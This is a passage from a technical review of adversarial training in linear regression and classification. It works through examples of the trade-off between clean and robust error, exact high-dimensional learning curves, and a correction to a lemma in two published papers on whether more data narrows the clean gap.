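The example confirms this if we change only the norm. Among the vectors that fit the training point and its perturbations, we now choose the one with the smallest average squared output, $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$. With uncorrelated coordinates, this moves most of the weight to the lower-variance direction and gives $(\tfrac{10}{11}, \tfrac{1}{11}, 1)$. Its clean error is $\tfrac{1}{11}$, or about 0.09, compared with 2.75 for the shortest vector, so the perturbations did contain useful information. Choosing this norm requires knowing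 $\Sigma$, which we can estimate from unlabelled inputs.

In the staircase example, the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are waves. Slow waves, which describe the overall shape of the function, have large eigenvalues, and rapid ones have small eigenvalues. A perturbation close to a training point has components of both kinds, so fitting a small local step also disturbs the overall shape, where errors add more to clean error.

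The effect is not peculiar to Euclidean length. An appendix to the 2020 paper constructs a case for the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. The true weights are all 1, and the possible inputs include

$$x_1 = (1.5,\, 1,\, 0), \qquad x_2 = (0,\, 1,\, 1.5), \qquad x_3 = (1.5,\, 0,\, 1),$$

all with output 2.5. (The paper has a general constant where these have 0.5.) If the sample contains only $x_1$, the normal fit is $(\tfrac53, 0, 0)$. This predicts $x_3$ perfectly and outputs 0 for $x_2$. Adding $x_2$ as a consistent perturbation of $x_1$ switches the fit to $(0, 2.5, 0)$, which predicts $x_2$ perfectly and outputs 0 for $x_3$. Clean error rises whenever $x_3$ is more common than $x_2$.

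In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) found the same mechanism in a problem without an adversary. They studied models that rely on a feature with no effect on the answer, such as the mention of a social group when judging whether a comment is toxic. Removing the feature imposes the true constraint that changing it leaves the output the same. In their noiseless linear model, removing it could still raise error.

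One of Khani and Liang's examples has true weights $(2, 2, 2)$ and a single training point $(1, 0, 0)$. The spurious feature equals the core features weighted by $(1, 2, -2)$. The minimum-norm fit without the spurious feature is $(2, 0, 0)$. Including the feature makes the fit behave like $(2, 2, -2)$, which corrects the second weight but moves the third further from its true value. If the second and third features are uncorrelated, removing the spurious feature raises error when the second has more than three times the variance of the third. Khani and Liang also trained convolutional networks on photographs of celebrities and on online comments, and average accuracy fell when they removed the spurious feature. This supports the mechanism outside linear models, although ignoring one known feature is a much simpler invariance than resisting every small change to a picture.

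### Noise, exact fitting and class labels

Theorem 1 assumes exact outputs, but in adversarial training a perturbed input gets the same label as the original input, including any error in that label. Suppose the output of the training point in the example has noise with variance $\sigma^2$. This noise carries over into the first two weights of the augmented fit, and the increase in expected clean error grows from 1.75 to $1.75 + 2.75\sigma^2$. Even under the equal-variance condition, noise can make the augmented fit worse than the normal fit. With variances of 1 in the first two directions, this happens once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 1.

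Noise also makes exact fitting harmful to robustness. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied smooth functions without assuming a linear model. When estimators fit noisy data exactly, their clean error can still fall at the best possible rate. But their robust error is worse than necessary, because an adversary can move a test input onto a nearby training point with a large label error, which an exact fit reproduces.

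Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that fitting noiseless data exactly can raise robust error in ordinary linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs. A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of $\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the squared loss and so prevents an exact fit, lowered robust error even though it did not improve clean error. The penalty shrinks the part of the estimate perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which is the part that consistent perturbations exploit.

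This weakens the worked example as an argument for fitting perturbations. If the third variance is 1, fitting only the original training point with a ridge penalty of weight 1 gives $(0, 0, \tfrac12)$, with a clean error of 1.25 and a robust error of about 2.39. Both are lower than the augmented fit's 2.75. The trade-off between the two exact fits is real, but someone who cared most about robustness and could fit the data inexactly would choose neither.

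The theorem also measures squared error, whereas image classifiers make discrete mistakes. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, analysed both regression and classification with augmentation that draws new random alterations at every training step. Such augmentation acts like a ridge penalty, which helps by limiting the fitting of noise. It also changes the relative sizes of the eigenvalues of the data covariance, which can help or harm. Augmentation was most harmful in overparameterised regression, and much of the harm disappeared in classification, because a biased output often still has the right sign.

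The worked example behaves the same way. If the class is the sign of the output, the inputs are Gaussian and the third variance is 1, the normal fit mislabels 25% of inputs and the augmented fit about 31.5%. This is a much smaller proportional increase than in squared error, which rises from 1 to 2.75. When the second variance is between 3 and 4, fitting the perturbations raises squared error but mislabels fewer inputs.

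### Added points and a true adversary

The augmented fit uses a fixed list of added points, while adversarial training searches a whole perturbation set for the worst one. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, analysed the true min-max problem for an adversary who may change each input by any vector of length up to $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum has an exact formula, which turns the objective into

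$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i - x_i^\top\theta| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the one that limits the adversary. A Euclidean limit gives the Euclidean norm, and a limit on the largest change to any coordinate gives the $\ell_1$ norm. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that when the training inputs are linearly independent and there are fewer of them than parameters, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm solves this problem for every radius up to a threshold, which they compute from the data. For a Euclidean adversary below the threshold, adversarial training can therefore return the normal fit, so the two have the same clean error.

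In the worked example, the threshold radius is 1. Below it, adversarial training returns $(0, 0, 1)$, and above it the solution jumps to the zero vector, which predicts 0 for every input. A ball that contains the perturbation $(1, 1, -1)$ must have a radius of at least $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, which is above the threshold, so training against this adversary never returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. The ball includes both perturbations that change the correct output and perturbations that don't, and the only linear function that is constant in every direction is zero.

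Donhauser and colleagues point out that if the adversary may use every short perturbation that is consistent, meaning perpendicular to $\theta^*$, fitting them all reveals the direction of $\theta^*$. Without noise, training then recovers $\theta^*$, as in the spanning condition of Corollary 1. The harm in Theorem 1 therefore requires a perturbation set with enough consistent directions to change the fit but too few to determine $\theta^*$.

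This limits how far the linear result applies to pixel perturbations. If the model is linear in the pixels, a full ball of consistent perturbations exists only when $\theta^*$ is zero. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this restriction by letting the model be linear in features computed from the input, as a spline is. A function can then be constant within a small ball of inputs and still vary between balls. This doesn't settle whether a trained network resembles such a model closely enough for the theorem to apply.

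For classifiers that may take any shape, Morris and colleagues proved a finite-sample guarantee for the true min-max problem. With enough data, their unlimited-data bounds on the distance between the adversarially trained boundary and the most accurate one also hold with high probability. The guarantee needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ samples in $d$ dimensions, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8, that is more than $10^{6900}$ images.

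## How large is the cost for a given number of samples per parameter?

Theorem 1 gives the change in clean error for one training set, but not how large the change usually is. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the exact clean and robust errors of adversarial training for one family of problems, as a function of the number of samples per parameter. The adversary may use any perturbation up to a given length, including ones that change the correct output, so the results include a permanent trade-off as well as an effect of limited data.

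### The model

Each input $x$ consists of $p$ independent standard normal numbers, so the population covariance $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. The output is $y = x^\top\theta^* + w$, where $w$ is normal noise. The adversary may add any vector $u$ with $\|u\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. The number of samples $n$ and the number of parameters $p$ grow together, with the ratio $\delta = n/p$ fixed. When $\delta$ is below 1, the model is overparameterised.

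The squared length of $\theta^*$ and the noise variance both grow in proportion to $p$. Dividing them by $p$ gives the fixed values $V^2$ and $\sigma^2$, respectively. The errors below are also divided by $p$.

Under this scaling, a small perturbation can change the output a lot. With 1,000 parameters, a typical input has length 32, so a radius of 0.5 is only 1.6% of that length. If the adversary moves the input by the full radius along $\theta^*$, the true output shifts by $0.5\,\|\theta^*\|_2$, which is half of its standard deviation.

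### The worst perturbation

Let $r = y - x^\top\theta$ be the residual on one sample. Adding $u$ to the input changes it to $r - u^\top\theta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $u^\top\theta$ lies between $-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$, and it reaches either end when $u$ has full length and is parallel to $\theta$. The adversary picks the sign that moves the residual away from zero, which gives the worst-case loss that Ribeiro and colleagues used:

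$$\max_{\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(r-u^\top\theta\big)^2 = \big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\,|r| + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary squared loss and the last is a ridge penalty. The middle term also penalises length, but more heavily when residuals are large, so the total penalty adjusts to the noise. Choosing a good penalty for ridge regression requires knowing the noise level. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary has good error bounds at a radius chosen without that knowledge. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends this to kernel methods, which fit nonlinear functions, though it gives only upper bounds on the error.

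For a fixed $\theta$ and a fresh input, the residual is normal with mean zero, and its variance is the noise variance plus $\|\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80. The two errors are therefore

$$R_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = \sigma^2 + \tfrac1p\|\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2,$$

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = R_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\tfrac{\|\theta\|_2}{\sqrt p}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{clean}}(\theta)} + \varepsilon^2\,\tfrac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{p}.$$

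Clean error here includes the noise, so it can never fall below $\sigma^2$.

### The best achievable curve

Both formulas depend on $\theta$ only through its length and its distance from $\theta^*$. Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to $\theta^*$ points in the same direction. The best predictors are therefore shrunken copies $c\,\theta^*$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. For $\sigma = V = 1$ and a test radius of 0.5, the formulas give:

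| Factor $c$ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Any row of this table is achievable with unlimited data and computing power, but no linear predictor has both the clean error of the first row and the robust error of the fifth, so more data cannot remove the trade-off. Shrinking by a tenth raises clean error by 0.01 and lowers robust error by 0.11, whereas going from a factor of 0.6 to 0.5 raises clean error by 0.09 and lowers robust error by less than 0.01. Robust error is lowest at a factor of about 0.52, where clean error is 1.23, and shrinking further makes both errors worse. If the test radius is $\sqrt\pi/2$, about 0.89, or more, the most robust linear predictor is the one that always outputs zero.

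The trade-off in the table arises because moving an input along $\theta^*$ changes its correct output, but robust error still compares the prediction with the original output. Consistent perturbations, which are perpendicular to $\theta^*$, avoid this conflict. If the adversary could use only these, it could not change the output of any copy of $\theta^*$. The clean and robust errors of $\theta^*$ would then both be 1.00, and the trade-off would disappear.

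### The curves at finite sample sizes

Adversarial training has to estimate $\theta^*$ from noisy data, so its errors lie above the best achievable curve. Javanmard and colleagues held the test radius at 0.5 and varied the training radius. Each value of $\delta$ gives its own curve of clean and robust errors, which starts at normal training, where the training radius is zero.

These starting points come from normal training, which is ordinary least squares when $\delta$ is above 1 and has clean error $\sigma^2\delta/(\delta-1)$. For $\sigma = V = 1$, the robust error is 2.05 times the clean error. The clean and robust errors are 2.00 and 4.10 at two samples per parameter, and 1.11 and 2.28 at ten. With unlimited data they reach 1.00 and 2.05, the values in the table's first row. Javanmard and colleagues proved that the rest of the curve converges too. For every point on the best achievable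 curve, there is a training radius that gives errors approaching that point as $\delta$ grows.

For a positive training radius there is no such short formula, because the estimate depends on the whole random data matrix $X$ in a complicated way. The proof removes this dependence in stages. It first rewrites training as a saddle-point problem in which $X$ appears only in the product $u^\top X z$. Here $z$ is the scaled error $(\theta-\theta^*)/\sqrt p$, and $u$ is now a vector of multipliers with one entry per sample. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, which goes back to Yehoram Gordon, then allows the replacement

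$$u^\top X z \;\longrightarrow\; \|z\|_2\, g^\top u + \|u\|_2\, h^\top z,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are independent vectors of standard normal numbers. The new problem has the same limiting behaviour, but it contains $n + p$ random numbers instead of $n \times p$. Its solution can be found by optimising over directions first, which leaves only lengths and a few auxiliary variables. In the limit the remaining random averages settle to constants, and what is left is a smooth problem in five numbers, convex in two of them and concave in the other three. A computer solves it quickly.

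One of the five numbers gives the limiting distance between the estimate and $\theta^*$, and together they give the estimate's length. These are the only two quantities in the error formulas, so the theorem gives the actual errors for any $\delta$, noise level and training radius, whereas most results in this field give bounds with unknown constants. Simulations with 1,000 parameters closely matched the predicted curves.

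### When adversarial training lowers clean error

Below one sample per parameter, training at a small or moderate radius lowered clean error in this model, and the drop was steeper the closer $\delta$ was to 1. At ten samples per parameter, clean error stayed almost level until a training radius of about 0.15, then began to rise. The staircase problem had the opposite pattern, with a clean gap that started positive and shrank with more data.

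Shrinkage explains both halves of the result. Suppose $\delta$ is above 1, and multiply the least-squares estimate by a factor $c$. Its clean error becomes

$$\sigma^2 + (1-c)^2V^2 + c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta-1}.$$

The middle term is the signal lost by shrinking, and the last term is the noise the estimate has picked up, which shrinking reduces. With $\sigma = V = 1$ and two samples per parameter, multiplying the estimate by 0.52 lowers clean error from 2.00 to 1.50. With ten samples per parameter, it raises clean error from 1.11 to 1.26, because there is little noise to remove and the lost signal adds as much error as before.

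For small radii, Javanmard and colleagues also derived how fast clean error initially falls. With $\sigma = V = 1$, the rate per unit of training radius is

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\delta}{(\delta-1)^2}.$$

This is 3.19 at two samples per parameter and 0.20 at ten. It goes to infinity as $\delta$ approaches 1, where least squares amplifies noise without limit. It never reaches zero, so a small enough radius always helps a little in this model.

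The size of the benefit depends on what counts as normal training. Javanmard and colleagues compared adversarial training with a fit that has no penalty at all. In this model an optimally weighted ridge penalty gives the lowest clean error available to any method that treats all directions alike, and adversarial training with a Euclidean adversary is such a method. For $\sigma = V = 1$, the comparison is:

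| Samples per parameter | Clean error, no penalty | Clean error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 0.8 | 5.20 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Below one sample per parameter, the fit without a penalty is worse than always predicting zero, which has a clean error of 2.00, so almost any shrinkage would improve the fit. Adversarial training would never do better here than a ridge penalty tuned for clean error, so the negative clean gap comes from regularisation and has little to do with robustness. At ten samples per parameter, even perfect shrinkage can reduce clean error by only about 0.01, which is why the harm appears so soon.

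This also reconciles the result with Theorem 1. The theorem's mechanism cannot operate here because Javanmard and colleagues' inputs vary equally in all directions. The harm at large $\delta$ comes from perturbations that change the correct output, and the benefit at small $\delta$ comes from noise. Without noise, the benefit disappears at every sample size. Above one sample per parameter, least squares then recovers $\theta^*$ exactly. Below that, it recovers the part of $\theta^*$ that the data determine, and shrinking that part only adds error.

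If unequal variances and too few samples cause the loss of accuracy in real classifiers, the clean gap should shrink with more data. If noise and conflicting labels are the main cause, the gap should start low or negative and grow towards a permanent value as data is added. The CIFAR-10 curves of Raghunathan and colleagues follow the first pattern. The neural-network curves of Tsipras and colleagues follow the second, as Javanmard and colleagues point out. Both mechanisms could be at work in the same network, and their effects can't be separated using either set of curves.

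### The threshold radius

Adversarial training in overparameterised regression returns the minimum-norm interpolator for any radius up to the threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues found, whether or not the outputs are noisy.

The reason is the middle term of the expanded loss. An exact fit has zero residuals, so its adversarial loss is just $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$. Making $\theta$ shorter requires some non-zero residuals. Shortening it by a small amount $\Delta$ lowers the last term by about $2\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2\,\Delta$, but the middle term adds about $2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ times the average absolute residual. The total loss can fall only if $\varepsilon\Delta$ exceeds that average, which is impossible when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A ridge penalty has no such threshold, because small residuals add almost nothing to a squared loss. Even a tiny ridge penalty therefore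 shortens the estimate.

For a Euclidean adversary the threshold is

$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{(XX^\top)^{-1}y}{\|\hat\theta\|_2},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the minimum-norm interpolator and $\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of $\hat\alpha$ in absolute value. In Javanmard and colleagues' model with $\sigma = V = 1$, it comes to about 0.24 for 500 samples and 1,000 parameters. With 800 samples and the same number of parameters, it is only about 0.07. Clean error in the overparameterised regime therefore stays level before it falls, and the level stretch is shorter near one sample per parameter. For fixed $\delta$ the threshold falls very slowly as the problem grows, roughly as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so the limiting curves have no exactly level stretch even though any finite experiment does.

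At the other extreme, Ribeiro and colleagues proved that training returns the zero vector once the radius reaches $\|X^\top y\|_2/\|y\|_1$. For 500 samples and 1,000 parameters, this radius is about 2. All the shrinkage happens between these two radii.

They compared $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training with the Lasso, a standard regularisation method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. The weights changed in almost the same way as each method's setting varied, and both methods set some weights to zero.

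### The double-descent peak

The threshold also helps to explain what adversarial training does to double descent. In double descent, test error rises to a peak as the number of parameters approaches the number of samples, and then falls again as the model grows further. For normal training in this model with $\sigma = V = 1$, clean error is $\delta/(\delta-1)$ above one sample per parameter and

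$$2 + \frac{\delta^2}{1-\delta}$$

below it. It is infinite at exactly one sample per parameter and falls back towards 2 for very large models. The lowest values are on the other side of the peak, where samples far outnumber parameters.

Javanmard and colleagues found that the peak remains under adversarial training but moves towards larger models as the training radius grows. The threshold probably explains this shift. With 1.25 parameters per sample, a radius of 0.24 is well above the threshold, so training shrinks the estimate and avoids much of the normal fit's clean error of 5.20. With two parameters per sample, the same radius is only just at the threshold, so training reproduces the normal fit and its clean error of 2.50. Shrinkage therefore lowers the error near the old peak but not further out, which moves the highest point to a larger model size.

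Even where a larger model has a higher threshold, it may be more robust to only some adversaries. With 60 samples, the threshold rose as Ribeiro and colleagues added features, which makes the minimum-norm interpolator more robust to adversaries whose dual norm it minimises. But the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm can become more vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations as features are added, and Ribeiro and colleagues' upper bound on that vulnerability grows with $\sqrt p$.

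### Unequal variances and gradient descent

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derived exact learning curves for general covariances. The curves describe stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once, with a number of updates proportional to the number of parameters.

For squared loss, adversarial training behaves like ridge regression with a penalty that changes as training proceeds. If $s$ is the square root of the current clean error and $a$ is the current length of the parameter vector, on the same scale, the penalty is

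$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\, s/a}{1 + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\, a/s}.$$

The penalty is large when the error is large relative to the weights, and it shrinks as the fit improves. If the ratio $a/s$ converges, training converges to the ridge solution $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\theta^*$, which multiplies the true weight along a direction with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$.

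Setting all variances to 1 recovers the best achievable curve. At $\sigma = V = 1$ and radius 0.5, the penalty that satisfies the formula at the optimum is 0.93, and $1/1.93$ is the factor of 0.52 found above. With the same penalty, a direction with variance 10 would keep 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.1 only 10%. The permanent cost in clean error is nevertheless small in both cases:

$$v\left(\frac{\lambda}{v+\lambda}\right)^2$$

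for each unit of squared true weight, which is 0.07 at variance 10 and 0.08 at variance 0.1. It is largest where the variance equals the penalty, at 0.23. High-variance directions lose little weight, and errors in low-variance directions barely affect predictions. The permanent cost therefore depends on where the signal lies, and the equal-variance model with its variance of 1 happens to be close to the worst case.

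Sabelli also found that no constant learning rate is guaranteed to move the parameters steadily closer to the solution in adversarial training, even without noise. In normal training without noise, any constant rate below a fixed limit does this. The difference arises because individual samples still have positive adversarial loss at the solution, so their updates keep moving the parameters, and the largest safe step shrinks to zero as the parameters approach the solution. A measured clean gap may therefore partly reflect the learning-rate schedule, even in a convex problem.

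### Other norms

Limits on pixel perturbations usually cap the change to each coordinate, and the Gaussian comparison method gives no explicit formulas for that case. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) instead uses an argument based on Lagrangian duality that works for any norm and any covariance. The argument covers only unlimited data and gives the lowest robust error up to a constant factor.

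The near-optimal predictor minimises

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*) + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is again the dual of the adversary's norm. For the worked example with radius 0.5, this is a ridge penalty of 0.25, which shrinks $\theta^*$ by a factor of 0.8. Its robust error of 1.85 is about 5% above the true minimum of 1.76, so the approximation is good here.

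Dohmatob and Scetbon call the clean error of this predictor a free-lunch threshold. Accepting at least that much clean error makes it possible to get the best possible robust error, up to a constant factor, while requiring a lower clean error may mean giving up some robustness.

The size of the cost depends heavily on the norm. One example in the paper has a million independent input coordinates with standard deviation 0.001, of which 10,000 have a true weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, and no noise. The output has a standard deviation of 0.1. An adversary who may change every coordinate by 0.0001, a tenth of its standard deviation, can shift the output of the true parameter by 1, because 10,000 small changes add up. The true parameter then has zero clean error but a robust error of 1, a hundred times the error of always predicting zero, which is 0.01 with or without the adversary.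 More training data would not help.

### Classification

For classifiers, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) separates the damage done by consistent perturbations from the damage done by other perturbations. It builds on *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024), which gives exact high-dimensional errors for adversarially trained binary classifiers. In the basic model, inputs are Gaussian, the label is the sign of $x^\top\theta^*$, and a consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to $\theta^*$. This requirement is stricter than leaving the label unchanged, so the paper's consistent robust error is a lower bound on the damage from label-preserving perturbations.

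A consistent perturbation can exploit only the part of the learned parameter $\hat\theta$ that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$. For a Euclidean adversary and no label noise, this gives an exact relation between the two kinds of robust error:

$$R^{\text{consistent}}_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) = R_{\text{rob}}(\rho\,\varepsilon), \qquad \rho = \frac{\|\hat\theta_\perp\|_2}{\|\hat\theta\|_2}.$$

Restricting the adversary to consistent perturbations is therefore the same as multiplying its radius by $\rho$, the sine of the angle between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, clean error is this angle divided by 180 degrees, so $\rho$ is 0.31 at 10% clean error and 0.03 at 1%. As the classifier becomes more accurate, the effective radius of a consistent adversary shrinks toward zero, while an unrestricted adversary keeps its full radius.

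More samples per dimension lowered every measure of robust error that Vilucchio and colleagues computed, and the consistent version fell faster. Consistent robust error never reaches zero at a finite ratio of samples to dimensions, because even the best possible estimator leaves some angle between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$. That estimator's clean error falls only in inverse proportion to the ratio. In high dimensions, even a small angle matters. In one example, with inputs of length about 1 in $d$ dimensions, a consistent perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ flipped half of the labels. For an input with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 1.8% of its length.

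These results support the limited-data explanation for robust error under consistent perturbations in linear classifiers. They provide less evidence about the clean gap, because Vilucchio and colleagues tracked how robust error changes with the amount of data and did not focus on how much clean error adversarial training adds compared with normal training.

"When Limited Training Data Makes Robust Models Less Accurate" also varies the size of the model separately from the difficulty of the problem. In this version, the label depends on $d$ hidden variables, and the classifier receives $p$ noisy features computed from them. Both the ridge penalty and the training radius were tuned for each case. More data still lowered all the errors, but the best number of features varied with the sample size.

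Over the plotted range, adding features slightly raised the share of inputs that a consistent perturbation changes from correctly to incorrectly classified, but it lowered consistent robust error. Since consistent robust error is the sum of that share and clean error, clean error must have fallen by more than the share rose. For extremely large models, both trends reverse. A trained two-layer network showed the same qualitative trends on the same data, although the exact theory covers only models whose features stay fixed during training.

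## Does more training data always shrink the cost?

More data lowered every robust error in Vilucchio and colleagues' model, but it does not always narrow the clean gap. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studied a simple classification problem in which the gap either grows and then shrinks as data is added, or keeps growing. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) concluded that more data can also make the adversarially trained model worse on unaltered inputs. Both papers use an incorrect formula for the robust classifier. Correcting it halves the gap without changing the shape of its curve, but removes the most surprising part of the second paper.

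### Two Gaussian classes and a linear loss

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given the label, coordinate $j$ of the input is normal with mean $y\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, independently of the others, and every $\mu_j$ is positive or zero. The classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, and training minimises a linear loss with bounded weights:

$$\ell(x,y;w) = -y\,w^\top x, \qquad |w_j| \le W \text{ for every } j.$$

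The loss is negative when the prediction is right. Without the bound $W$, it would fall forever as the weights grew. Its advantage is that the training data enter only through the average

$$u = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,$$

whose coordinate $u_j$ estimates $\mu_j$ with a standard error of $\sigma_j/\sqrt n$. Normal training gives each coordinate the weight $W\,\text{sign}(u_j)$. The average loss on unaltered inputs is $-w^\top\mu$, called the clean loss here to distinguish it from clean error, the share of mistakes.

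The adversary can move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. The class centres are $2\mu_j$ apart in coordinate $j$, so when $\varepsilon > \mu_j$ the adversary can move one class's centre past the midpoint. Because the two Gaussians overlap, even a tiny movement slightly changes the odds of each label, so the perturbations in this model are never consistent.

### The published theorems

Suppose all coordinates have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Chen and colleagues proved that the clean gap, measured in the linear loss, is never negative. If $\varepsilon < \mu$, it grows at least until

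$$n = 2\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big)\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2$$

and eventually shrinks to zero. (For small $\varepsilon$, a constant of 3/2 replaces the factor with the logarithm.) If $\varepsilon > \mu$, the gap grows at every sample size, towards a limit that they give as $2\mu W$ per coordinate. In the terms of this report's subject, the trade-off is finite-sample below $\mu$ and permanent above it.

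Min and colleagues asked about the adversarially trained model's own clean loss, without comparing it to normal training. They described three regimes, separated by $\mu$ and by two constants $0 < \delta_1 < \delta_2 < 1$ whose values the theorem leaves open:

| Regime | Radius | Published claim about clean loss as data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Weak adversary | $\varepsilon < \delta_1\mu$ | Falls at every sample size |
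| Medium adversary | $\delta_2\mu < \varepsilon < \mu$ | Falls, rises, then falls again |
| Strong adversary | $\varepsilon \ge \mu$ | Rises, after a possible short fall |

The medium regime shows double descent in the number of samples, rather than the more familiar double descent in model size. According to the theorem, the rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$ from below.

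### Deriving the robust classifier

For a linear loss, the adversary's best move is to shift each coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This adds $\varepsilon|w_j|$ to the loss from each coordinate, so adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_j \big(-w_j u_j + \varepsilon|w_j|\big), \qquad |w_j| \le W.$$

Each coordinate can be solved separately. A weight with the same sign as $u_j$ contributes $-|w_j|(|u_j|-\varepsilon)$, which is negative only if $|u_j|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A weight with the opposite sign contributes $|w_j|(|u_j|+\varepsilon)$, which is never negative. The minimiser is therefore

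$$w_j = \begin{cases} W\,\text{sign}(u_j) & \text{if } |u_j| > \varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } |u_j| < \varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

Adversarial training keeps a feature if its estimated signal is larger than the adversary's reach and drops it otherwise.

Both papers instead use $w_j = W\,\text{sign}\big(u_j - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(u_j)\big)$. This agrees with the minimiser when $|u_j|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, but when $|u_j|$ is smaller, it gives $-W\,\text{sign}(u_j)$, a weight of maximum size with the wrong sign. For example, when $u_j = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $W = 1$, the formula gives −1, the worst weight allowed. The training objective is 1.4 at that weight, compared with 0.4 at a weight of 1 and zero at a weight of 0.

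The mistake is in a lemma in the appendix of *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. The proof correctly shows that the best weight cannot have the opposite sign to $u_j$, and uses this to simplify the objective. It then optimises the simplified expression over all weights, including those with the opposite sign, for which the expression is not valid. Min and colleagues reused the lemma unchanged. Another appendix of the earlier paper, on regression with a single training point, handles the corresponding case correctly and finds a weight of zero.

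The conference versions of both papers repeat the theorems without correction. The 2021 version by Min and colleagues still describes the medium regime as a double descent, and its proceedings page has no erratum.

### The corrected losses

The effect of the correction is easiest to see with one coordinate, $\mu = W = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and a radius of 0.9, which is just below the class mean. The average over training sets has a closed form because $u$ is normal:

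| Samples | Normal training | Adversarial training | Clean gap | Adversarial training, published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.35 | 0.03 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.68 | −0.51 | 0.17 | −0.34 |
| 16 | −0.95 | −0.58 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.69 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.94 | 0.06 | −0.89 |

All columns except the clean gap are clean losses, and the gaps come from unrounded values.

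Normal and adversarial training return different weights only when $|u|$ is below $\varepsilon$. Normal training then returns $W\,\text{sign}(u)$ and adversarial training returns 0, a difference of $W$, whereas the published formula gives a difference of $2W$. The true gap is therefore half the published one at every sample size. All of Chen and colleagues' results on when the gap rises and falls still hold, but its limit for $\varepsilon > \mu$ becomes $\mu W$ per coordinate.

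The double descent does not survive. In the last column, the loss falls to −0.34, rises to −0.20 and falls again, but the true loss falls all the way down. For one coordinate it equals

$$-\mu W\big[\Pr(u > \varepsilon) - \Pr(u < -\varepsilon)\big].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below $\mu$, more data makes $u$ concentrate around $\mu$, so the first probability rises and the second falls. The clean loss therefore decreases with every added sample. With several coordinates, the total loss is the sum of the coordinate losses, so the same is true whenever $\varepsilon$ is below the smallest mean, which is the condition in the theorem on the medium regime. The weak and medium regimes are one regime, in which more data always helps.

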